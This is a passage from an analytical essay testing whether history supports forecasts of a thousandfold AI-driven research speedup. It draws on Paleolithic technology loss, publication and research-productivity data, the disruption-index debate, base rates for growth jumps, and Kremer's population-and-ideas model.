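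Allowing for lost techniques in wood, fibre and memory could lower the multiplier a good deal. DeLong's index slightly more than doubles in the 40,000 years before 8000 BC. If the full stock of techniques grew sixteenfold instead, the doubling time would be 10,000 years, and the modern multiplier would fall from 1,000 to about 300. But no such allowance could make growth in the early Paleolithic look nearly that fast. For the whole 3.3 million years to have a doubling time as short as 33,000 years, which a multiplier of 1,000 requires, technology would have had to double a hundred times, growing by a factor of about 10^30.

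People also lost techniques. The best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits on record. They made no bone tools and ate no scaly fish, although their ancestors had done both. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the island's small population caused these losses. He reasoned that most learners end up a little worse than the expert they copy and very few end up better, so a small group may have too few exceptional learners to preserve a difficult skill.

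Others doubt that the Tasmanians forgot anything they needed. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the size of a toolkit depends mainly on how people get their food and how risky this is, and that Tasmania's tools suited its conditions. In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists challenged the wider claim that population size explains how complex a people's technology is, and Henrich and several colleagues defended it. Both sides accept that the bone tools disappeared, but they dispute whether people lost a skill or dropped one that was no longer worth the effort.

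According to *The acheulean handaxe*, signs of modern behaviour such as those found at African sites from 90,000 to 70,000 years ago disappear between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and return later. Roots of Progress speculates that people invented better tools many times and lost them when a tribe died out or failed to teach its children. Basic toolmaking seems to have been harder to lose. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gaps between dated African sites of the earliest stone industry long enough to suggest that human ancestors had ever lost the ability to make stone tools. The skill could still have died out in one region and survived in another.

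Lost inventions matter here because Alexander was talking about research. If Paleolithic people kept rediscovering the same things, they were making discoveries faster than their technology improved. Some of the speedup since then would come from writing and larger populations, which made knowledge harder to lose, and the rate of discovery would have risen less than the rate of technological progress. Nobody knows how much less, because an invention that died with its inventor usually leaves no trace.

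### Did farming speed things up?

A study of radiocarbon dates casts doubt on the idea, common in histories of long-run growth, that growth sped up sharply when farming began. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly collected 7,900 dates from archaeological sites in Wyoming and Colorado. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of dates from each period roughly indicates how many people lived then, after correcting for older material being less likely to survive.

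Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago these people lived by hunting and gathering, and their numbers grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Zahid and colleagues found that this matched, within the margin of error, a published estimate for Europe, where people were farming or taking it up. Figures for Australia and for North America as a whole were similar. The researchers suggest that climate or human biology set the long-run growth rate, however people got their food.

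The archaeologist Robert Bettinger welcomed the result in a commentary, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016). But there is good evidence that farming made populations grow faster, at least at first. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) found a larger share of children's skeletons in cemeteries after farming arrived, a sign of higher birth rates. Radiocarbon dates from Europe also showed faster growth. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates a marked change in population growth in southern Japan to about a century after the first rice farming there.

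Time-span bias may reconcile these findings. According to the Japanese study, its growth rates come from a short window and aren't directly comparable with others. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* covers a longer period in the central Mediterranean, where activity rose steeply from about 8,100 years ago, peaked 600 years later and then declined for roughly a thousand years. A boom like that is obvious over a few centuries but nearly disappears in an average over several thousand years. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado had booms too, and over single centuries their numbers rose or fell more than ten times as fast as the long-run trend.

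If the long-run rates were the same, farming is a poor example of an invention that sped up everything after it. The modern speedup also depends heavily on which foragers are used as the baseline. Population growth of 0.04% a year with unchanged incomes would raise DeLong's index by 0.02% a year, ten times his figure for the late Paleolithic. The modern rate is only about 100 times faster than that.

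They were not typical of the Paleolithic, however. They lived in a warming climate, on a continent that people had settled fairly recently. Zahid and colleagues also calculate that if the world's population had always grown at 0.04% a year to reach a billion in 1800, only a few people would have been alive about 50,000 years ago. There were certainly more than that, so the average growth rate must have been lower for much of the time before farming.

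## How fast science moves now, and whether it was still accelerating before AI

The modern pace of research, the other half of Alexander's comparison, is much better recorded than the Stone Age pace. Calculating a multiplier requires only the average pace over some recent period. But when Alexander says that the speedup is "not going to stop", he also assumes that research was still speeding up when AI arrived.

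### Counting papers

The longest continuous record of modern science is the number of publications. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four databases, one of which reaches back to 1665, and calculated the cumulative number of publications for each year up to 2018. A single growth curve fitted to all the data rises by 4.1% a year, doubling every 17.3 years, but a model with separate growth phases fits much better.

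| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675 to 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815 to 1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952 to 2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Growth was fastest in the nineteenth century. The slower phase after 1881 includes two depressions and both world wars. By this curve, researchers published about 26 times as many papers in 2018 as in 1952. But as with Adams's coal, the percentage growth rate didn't rise over that period, and it was slightly lower than in the nineteenth-century phase.

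The number of papers is a poor measure of scientific progress. Researchers can split one result into several papers, and a count gives the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA the same weight as one that nobody reads. Bornmann and colleagues warn that more publications may not mean more usable knowledge. They also cite a 2016 study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists, which found that individuals publish no more than they used to, after adjusting for co-authorship. The number of papers has probably grown mainly because there are more scientists, so it is closer to a measure of research effort than of results.

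### More researchers for the same growth

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to separate the two. (The *American Economic Review* published their paper in 2020.) They start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate of technology = research effort × research productivity

To measure effort, they divide spending on research and development by the average earnings of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, even if some of it went on equipment. Research productivity is then the percentage growth per researcher.

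Their best-known example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat this growth, roughly 35% a year, as constant from 1971 to 2014. They added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers and found that research effort rose 18-fold. With growth constant, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. The figure depends on how much of each company's spending counts as chip research, but their industry-wide estimates all lie between 8-fold and 26-fold.

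Keeping chip density doubling at a steady rate required ever more researchers. If the workforce had stayed at its 1971 size, progress by 2014 would have been slower, but not eighteen times slower, because the researchers would have used up fewer of the easy improvements. Suppose the difficulty of the next doubling depends only on how dense chips already are. Then the smaller workforce would have made chips about 1,100 times denser by 2014, instead of about three million times, and density would by then have been doubling roughly every eight years instead of every two.

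Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It has also fallen across the American economy as a whole, so new technologies haven't made up for existing ones getting harder to improve. Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort, because growth in output that extra labour and machinery can't explain fell by only a little under half. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that extends the result beyond the United States.

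These estimates have weaknesses. Productivity across an economy depends on more than research, and American firms also use foreign ideas. Some researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number may not double the supply of new ideas. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues consider halving the growth rate of research effort, an adjustment they call extreme. It would reduce the 18-fold rise in research effort on chips to about fourfold, still a large increase for the same rate of progress.

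DeLong's objection is more basic. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he finds it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. By his count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. He asks why anyone should be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two. Measured by density added per researcher instead of percentage gain, research productivity in chips rose about 165,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and say a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

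This disagreement is about whether researchers have become less effective, and it doesn't affect the doubling time, which was about two years throughout. Chip technology improved very fast for over four decades, but its percentage rate of improvement didn't go up.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Another way to look for a slowdown is to measure how much each new paper changes its field. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, did this using citations for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The idea is that later researchers can cite a discovery without citing the earlier work it replaced, but tend to cite both if the discovery built on that work.

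Their measure, the CD index, sorts later papers into those that cite only the paper in question, those that cite both it and at least one of its references, and those that cite only its references:

CD = (only the paper − both) ÷ (only the paper + both + only its references)

The result runs from −1, for work that consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that displaces it. Park and colleagues calculated it as of five years after publication. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA scores 0.62, while a 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham on calculating the structure of electrons scores −0.22. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant.

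Between 1945 and 2010, average disruption scores fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. But the number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed. The average fell because those papers made up a shrinking share of a much larger total.

The most serious criticism concerns papers with no recorded references. If the database lists no references for a paper, a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1, because no later work can be counted as citing its references. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in plotting software had left about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1 out of the original study's charts of score distributions, although the averages still included them. They checked random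 samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Such entries made up a larger share of the older records. When Holst and colleagues removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank considerably for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) dispute this criticism in their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They point out that the critics took most of their evidence on papers from a different database, in which about a fifth of the entries Park's team could check weren't research. It included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, none of which would be expected to cite anything. When they applied the critics' own statistical adjustment to their original data, they still found that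 disruptiveness fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010. They describe this as about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

The reply shows that some decline remains, but suggests that the critics were right about much of the original decline. A fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the 0.36 first reported for the physical sciences, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the adjustment also allows for changes in citation habits. The remaining fall is statistically significant, as Park and colleagues stress, but with over 22 million papers even a very small change would be. The comparison with Nobel winners is also less impressive than it sounds, since some Nobel-winning papers score below zero.

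*Nature* published the criticism and a reply on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to say that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. Their university, VUB, reported that almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected, though one of the researchers added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. The Economist, in *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, judged the question still open.

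Another reason to distrust the index is that reference lists have grown longer, which makes someone who cites a paper likelier to also cite something on its list. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) makes this criticism, and The Economist reports that the same researchers found disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Defenders reply in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) that the influence of the most-cited reference is what matters, however long the list. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

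Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, compared countries' scores on the index. Iraq and Nigeria came first, with more than half of their papers counting as disruptive, against 27% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the citation habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or the replacement of international references with local ones. This ranking makes it hard to have much confidence in the index as a measure of breakthroughs.

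The other side can point to many studies. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list 105 that report a trend, and most of them report a decline. Three of the five people who compiled the list wrote the original 2023 study, and many of the entries use versions of the same index on overlapping databases, so the list provides far fewer than 105 independent confirmations. Some of the studies don't use citations. One analysed the wording of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Not every study reports a decline, and one found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014.

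A 2025 study by Li and colleagues covers 41 million papers. The share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, science has been producing major breakthroughs at a steady rate. But papers with missing references get the highest possible score, so these errors could distort the count of breakthroughs as well as the average score.

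### Have output and progress come apart?

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor combined this research into a wider argument. They write that researchers published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet progress "by any available measure" has been constant or slowing. They call this the production-progress paradox. They give plate tectonics as an example of progress that more papers alone couldn't have brought. Before geologists knew that continents move, they tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of papers on cooling would have given them the right answer.

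Besides Bloom and Park, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the earlier discoveries about as highly as the later ones, despite the enormous growth in funding and staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the writer Matt Clancy, who found that in 1970 about 90% of Nobel-winning work had appeared in the previous 20 years. By 2015 this had fallen to 50%.

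Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the growth in the number of papers is part of the problem. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when a field publishes too many, its members fall back on the famous ones and overlook new ideas. Universities also reward people for publishing often, which discourages risky projects that might take years and yield a single paper. If this is what holds science back, AI tools that make papers easier to produce could make it worse.

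Their evidence supports the claim that progress hasn't kept up with effort much more strongly than the claim that progress has slowed. Each field has one Nobel Prize a year, however many great discoveries its scientists make. Comparing the winners shows whether the best work has become more impressive, but not whether there is more work just below that level. Prize-winning work may even be getting older because great discoveries are plentiful. If more deserve a prize than the committees can honour, a queue builds up and the average winner waits longer. In computer chips, one of the cases Bloom studied, the pace didn't slow during the period he measured.

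Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They write that the decline relative to inputs seems very clear, but that "it is less clear what is happening at an aggregate level". Their paradox then holds in a weaker form, in that 500 times as many papers haven't brought anything like 500 times the progress. That doesn't mean a year of science achieves less now than it did in 1950.

One reader also objected that the essay discusses AI similar to the language models of July 2025, while the people forecasting a century of progress in a decade have very different future systems in mind. That is a fair objection to using the essay against those forecasts, but it doesn't affect the historical evidence.

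### A high pace and a rising pace

Alexander's multiplier compares only the current rate of progress with the rate before farming, so it can't show whether research was still speeding up. Measured against DeLong's late Paleolithic rate of 0.002% a year, a hypothetical 1950 rate of 2.1% a year would give a multiplier of about 1,000 today if it had stayed the same, about 500 if it had halved, and about 2,000 if it had doubled. An estimate as rough as "like a thousand times" is consistent with all three.

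The evidence suggests that science is moving fast but is no longer accelerating. American productivity growth is lower than in the 1930s despite the 23-fold rise in research effort, and the fastest doubling of world output ended in 1975. Slower population growth may be part of the reason. Science still moves far faster than it did in the Paleolithic.

Steady percentage growth still counts as acceleration in absolute amounts. But the multipliers of about 1,000 come from percentage growth, so someone who uses one to show how much research has sped up can't switch to absolute amounts to show that it was still accelerating.

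This counts against Alexander's phrase "it's not going to stop" more than against his forecast. He told Patel that the old loop between people and ideas stalled around 1960, and he expects AI to restart it. A sceptic could reply that a 23-fold increase in American research effort failed to raise the growth rate. But that increase took about 75 years, during which researchers used up many of the easier ideas. If AI increased effort by the same factor within a year or two, there would be much less time for ideas to get harder to find, and the pace could rise sharply before they did.

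## Whether one speedup makes another believable

If research had stopped speeding up by the time AI arrived, Alexander can't simply extend a rising trend. His comparison with the Paleolithic still shows only that the pace of progress has risen enormously before, so a forecast of another large rise isn't absurd merely because the rise is large. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) calls a similar attitude the "ignorance story". On this view, economic growth has sped up greatly in the past, and anyone who lacks a deeper understanding of why should neither rule out another speedup nor confidently expect one.

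### What an existence proof refutes

Patel suggested starting from a probability of 0.01%, or odds of 9,999 to 1 against. To get from there to even odds, he would need evidence about 10,000 times likelier to appear if an intelligence explosion is coming than if it isn't. Starting from 1%, he would need evidence only 99 times likelier. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the starting probability, which is chosen before anyone has looked at AI.

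In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tries to work out where such figures come from. He thinks a claim strikes people as too wild when a simple view of the matter implies that it is very unlikely. For example, a founder may have good reasons for thinking her company will be the next Google, but very few start-ups become that successful. For AI, one such view he considers is that "the world simply doesn't change that fast." The rise since the Paleolithic shows that the world can change that much, but it took thousands of years.

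Kokotajlo's graph of world output also helps explain our intuitions about growth, since people today have only lived at the top of its spike. Karnofsky notes that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, so a modern person's sense of an ordinary century comes from a very unusual sample. But the shape of the graph is weaker evidence than it looks, because on an ordinary scale anything that grows by a steady percentage for long enough looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. A logarithmic scale is a fairer test because steady growth appears on it as a straight line, and Davidson shows that world output over the last 2,000 years still curves upward on that scale.

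An existence proof is an example that refutes the claim that something can't happen. One lottery winner proves that people can win, but is almost no help in estimating your own chance of winning. The thousandfold rise likewise refutes the belief that the pace of progress can't change by such a factor, and if Patel's 0.01% rested on that belief, he should raise that figure. He would still need to know how often such rises happen and whether AI is the sort of thing that causes them.

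Hanson expects another jump in growth at some point, but he is strict about what counts as a likely cause. In his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he counts perhaps five such jumps in all of history, including some before humans existed. He argues that if thousands of factors affect growth, there are millions of possible feedback loops, and nearly all of them cause no jump. For example, denser cities should produce more innovation, including better ways to make buildings taller, which makes cities denser still. He thinks machines able to replace nearly all workers could well cause the next jump. But he says an intelligence explosion needs strong arguments of its own, because being able to imagine a loop is no evidence that it is powerful.

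Alexander's reply to Patel went beyond the existence proof. He called "nothing ever happens" the most consistently wrong prediction of all. By one count it is among the most reliable. Someone who predicted at the start of every century since *Homo sapiens* appeared that the pace of progress wouldn't jump would have been right nearly every time in 3,000 attempts. (The few failures would have been very important ones.)

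Alexander's better argument is that anyone who expects AI to stop improving needs a reason. He described AI 2027 as almost conservative, since in it the trends don't change and nobody does anything insane. But a sceptic doesn't have to predict that AI will stop improving. Patel accepted a fivefold speedup and doubted only the step from there to a thousandfold one. Alexander's defence of that step depends on a very strong feedback loop in which AIs build better AIs, and the history of world output doesn't show whether the loop is that strong.

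### The base rate

The usual count has two large rises in the pace of progress, one with farming and one with industry. Two rises in the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* is two in 3,000 centuries, a chance of 1 in 1,500, or 0.07%, for any one century. Hanson's record of world output covers two million years, which lowers the chance to 0.01%. That happens to be Patel's figure, but he was discussing a forecast for the next few years. For a period of three years, the *Homo sapiens* count gives only 0.002%, so by this reckoning Patel was being generous. (If farming didn't really speed things up, as the radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado might suggest, these chances halve.)

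Counting by doublings of the economy gives a completely different answer. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled 8.9 times in the foraging period, 7.6 times in the farming period and at least 9.2 times in the industrial period up to about 2000. It has doubled a little more than once since then. That makes two jumps in about 27 doublings, or 7.4% per doubling. If output doubles every 20 years, the next century contains five doublings, and the chance of at least one jump is:

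1 − (1 − 0.074)⁵ ≈ 32%

This is nearly 500 times the chance from the *Homo sapiens* count, and both come from the same two events.

Hanson reasons a little differently in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He counts nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and says that if the number is similar in each era, "we seem already overdue for another transition." If the chance of a jump were a constant 7.4% per doubling, a jump could not be overdue, just as a run of tails does not make heads overdue. His conclusion requires eras to last for roughly the same number of doublings, and the evidence for this is two completed eras whose totals happen to be close.

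Other choices break the pattern. Hanson's simpler model needs an extra period between farming and industry, which lasted only 3.2 doublings. If one includes the era before humans, when the largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times, industry could have several doublings left. In his 2000 paper, Hanson calculated ten sample dates for the next jump using different versions of the assumption. Three of them (1963, 1976 and 1996) had already passed, and the others run from 2032 to 2162. When he refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, it put the arrival of the industrial mode in about 2060, compared with 2020 using the full data. He concluded that the model is less reliable about timing than about growth rates. In the abstract, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

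The timing of past jumps in growth is evidence against a constant chance per year. If two jumps fell at random within 300,000 years, the chance of both landing in the last 12,000 would be 0.04 × 0.04, or about 1 in 600. Something must have made jumps more likely in recent times, or made the second more likely once the first had happened. Hanson suggests that a larger economy has more chances to stumble on a faster way to grow. AI Impacts finds that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the size of the world economy, which fits his suggestion.

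But many other things grew along with the economy, and two jumps are too few to show which of them mattered. Hanson's blog post offers another possible way to time the jumps, by the number of people who have lived, which he says was roughly similar in each era. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, instead assumes that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Counting two such developments so far, he estimates a chance of about 1 in 130 a year at today's pace. He treats this as an upper limit on the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person), since the next transformative development could be something else.

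| What the chance depends on | Record or assumption | Chance in a century | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, last two million years | 2 jumps in 20,000 centuries | 0.01% | 0.0003% |
| Calendar time, *Homo sapiens* only | 2 jumps in 3,000 centuries | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| Doublings of output, Hanson's preferred model | 2 jumps in 27 doublings | 32% | about 1% |
| Doublings of output, Hanson's simpler model | 3 jumps in 27 doublings | 45% | about 2% |
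| Technological progress, Davidson's upper limit | 1 in 130 a year | 54% | about 2% |

Davidson ran into the same difficulty when he estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 while deliberately ignoring how good AI had become. Assuming a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year of trying, he gets 4.2% if people started trying in 1956, when AI research began. He gets 0.22% if the start date is 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. He calls the lower figure misleading because technology changes so much faster now than in ancient times.

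The last column of the table matters most for AI 2027. Even the favourable counts give only 1% or 2% for a period as short as three years, while Alexander put the chance of events moving as fast as in the scenario at about 20%. To get from 1% to 20%, he needs evidence that is about 25 times more likely if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. From Patel's starting point, he would need evidence that is 2,500 times more likely. A factor of 25 is large, but good evidence about AI could provide it. For example, METR found in its 2026 investigation inside Anthropic that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

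### Slow and continuous

The thousandfold rise since the Paleolithic took more than ten thousand years, and the forecast one would take a few. According to Davidson, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. So one tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the next about 500. (If the time had shrunk by the same factor again, growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s.)

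The forecast on the podcast was that the multiplier for AI research would rise from 5 to roughly 1,000 within about a year, doubling every seven weeks. Between 1400 and 1900, the growth rate of world output doubled about every 150 years. The comparison is rough because one field can speed up more easily than a whole economy. But the multiplier would double over a thousand times faster than the growth rate did, and the historical record has no precedent for that.

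When Patel objected that the earlier transitions were smoother, Alexander answered that he wasn't sure they were. Some models fit all of history to one smoothly accelerating curve, while others divide it into phases with sharp changes between them. His impression was that economists don't think the data are good enough to decide between them. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* also leaves it open whether modern growth came from continuous acceleration or from a fundamentally new mode.

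Hanson's paper shows how little the data settle. To let a transition be either sudden or gradual, he combines the output of the old economy, x, with that of the new one, y, like this:

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the total is the sum of the two economies. When a is very large, the total is close to the larger economy, so growth switches abruptly as the new one overtakes the old. When a is close to 0, the change is very gradual. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

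This suggests a sharp transition followed by a smooth one. However, the model's average error is 1.7%, against 1.8% for the version that adds everything up, so the two fit the data almost equally well. The series also has no population estimate between about 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC, the period just before farming began, so it is hard to say how sudden the change was.

So Alexander is right about the data, but this doesn't help him much, because nobody thinks the switch to farming or the switch to industry happened in a few years. Even on Hanson's account, in which the jumps are real and abrupt, the first took a few millennia and the second a few centuries.

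A better reply is to compare each transition with the pace of the economy it replaced. The IEEE Spectrum article points out that each one took much less time than the old economy needed to double. The transition to farming took a few millennia, about 1% of the foragers' doubling time, and the transition to industry took a few centuries, about a third of the farmers'. The same fractions of a 20-year doubling time are about three months and seven years, so another transition lasting a few years would fit the pattern.

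Whether that comparison is fair depends on what made the earlier transitions slow. If people could adopt new methods only as fast as the economy let them build things, the next transition should be faster. If the delay came from how long people take to grow up, learn and organise themselves, a richer economy might not shorten it much. Patel made the second kind of argument later in the episode. He said that people 200,000 years ago already had big advantages over other animals, but it took an enormous amount of cultural evolution to arrive at things like joint-stock companies, and a society of AI researchers might need a similar process. Alexander replied that companies would train their AIs to cooperate, which evolution could do only to a limited extent with humans.

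Kokotajlo made a different point, that people confuse "slow" with "continuous". In AI 2027 the multiplier rises very quickly from nothing to 5 and then to 25, but it passes through every value in between. Hanson's paper illustrates this with an unbroken growth curve, in which a new growth mode arrives as gradually, in the sense of his formula, as industry did. The new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when growth is only 6% faster than before (4.24% instead of 4%, for example). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040.

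This answers the objection that the scenario contains an impossible jump. But it gives no reason to expect such speed, and Kokotajlo didn't claim that it did. He said the real disagreement is about how fast things will go, and that it might be slower or faster than in his scenario.

Even people who take the long acceleration seriously are wary of using it for short-range forecasts. For the near future, Davidson gives more weight to the last 150 years, when income per head in the leading economies grew steadily at about 2% a year, because those data are more recent and better. He gives the longer record more weight the further ahead he looks. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that the argument from steady growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

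### Who chooses the analogy?

Fisher and Severini argue that forecasts of AI's effects depend much more on how people read history than on technical knowledge. They mainly criticise writers who treat a transformation as inevitable. They cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has written of "Moore's Law for everything", and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, whose book they criticise for treating technology as a force with a fate of its own. They say that anyone defending such a view has to show that machine intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that history works in much the same way over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The strongest version of the view also requires certainty about all three.

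They add that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so, because companies and governments that believe this will race to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the existence proof, because someone can say that large speedups are possible without assuming that history follows a law. It applies more to Alexander's "it's not going to stop" and to any argument that picks its examples to suit the conclusion. Someone who expects AI to change everything will think of farming and industry, while a sceptic can point to supersonic passenger flight, which began in the 1970s and ended in 2003.

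Hanson's list of eras shows how much freedom there is in choosing them. His IEEE Spectrum article tentatively places an era of the universe's growth before the growth of animal brains, while his blog post on factories puts the growth of genomes there instead. He admits that the early eras are very speculative, and it is hard to see what we could learn about research laboratories from the expansion of the universe.

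Anyone who plans for the future must assume something about growth, even if they reject historical analogies. The usual assumption, that growth will continue at its recent rate, is itself based on history. Davidson looked at a number of papers that project world output to 2100 and found that most simply assume technology advances at a constant percentage rate. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* defends a similar default on historical and theoretical grounds. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* treats steady growth as one of three possibilities to investigate, along with a radical increase and a decline back towards zero.

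Fisher and Severini accept some of this. They criticise sceptics who fit S-curves to many unrelated things, and they blame universities for dismissing questions about the very long run, which left them to people in the technology industry.

Although no default is neutral, some are better than others. Steady growth has the better data behind it and describes a world much more like the present one, but the case for it can look stronger than it is. Davidson discusses a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per head would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The organisers had shown the experts growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth, but gave them no information about the acceleration over earlier millennia or about what advanced AI might do. Davidson thinks some of them might have given explosive growth a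 higher probability if they had seen that information.

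## Whether the long acceleration can be extrapolated

An existence proof requires very little historical evidence. A more ambitious argument claims that the whole record follows a law that already held in the Stone Age and can be projected forward. Alexander mentioned one such law when he told Patel that, in some models, all of economic history lies on a single hyperbola. Growth is hyperbolic when its percentage rate rises as the total grows, and such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

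### People and ideas

The standard explanation for such a curve comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combines two older ideas. Thomas Malthus held that population grows until it reaches the limit that technology can support. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. An invention can benefit everyone, because any number of people can use an idea at once, which isn't true of a plough or a field.

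Let A be the level of technology and P the population, on a fixed amount of land. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, then

income per head = A ÷ ∛P

With the same methods, eight times as many people on the same land would each earn half as much.

Under Malthus's assumption, whenever income rises above subsistence, people have more surviving children until income falls back to that level. A ÷ ∛P therefore stays constant, so P is proportional to A³. Doubling technology multiplies population by eight, and for small changes population grows three times as fast as technology.

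Then add the inventors. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a certain percentage, so

growth rate of technology = g × P

where g is the inventiveness of one person. Since population grows three times as fast as technology,

growth rate of population = 3g × P

Twice as many people therefore grow twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and however many doublings you add, the total never passes 2,000 years. Solving the equation gives the same result:

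P after t years = P₀ ÷ (1 − 3gP₀t)

Here P₀ is the starting population. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero after 1 ÷ (3gP₀) years, and at that moment population is infinite.

The acceleration depends on the population, P, continuing to rise. If people become rich and their numbers level off, g × P is constant and technology grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. It still gets very large, but it never reaches infinity.

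Even this assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones, later one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed a more general equation:

growth rate of technology = g × P ÷ A^(1−φ)

When φ is 1, this is the simple version. When φ is below 1, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder, so a fixed population's technology grows at a slower and slower rate. Kremer's rough estimate of φ is 0.4. At that value, once a fixed population has quadrupled its technology, the technology's growth rate has fallen to 44% of what it was.

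Hyperbolic growth can continue even as further technological gains become much harder. In a Malthusian world, doubling technology leads to eight times as many inventors, so growth keeps speeding up unless the next gain also becomes at least eight times as hard.

### Kremer's tests

Using population estimates from one million BC to 1990, Kremer found that the world's annual population growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people. If technology had improved at a steady rate regardless of population, the growth rate would not have been related to population size. Kremer got similar results using only the figures after 200 BC, and found a clear positive relationship in three other sets of estimates.

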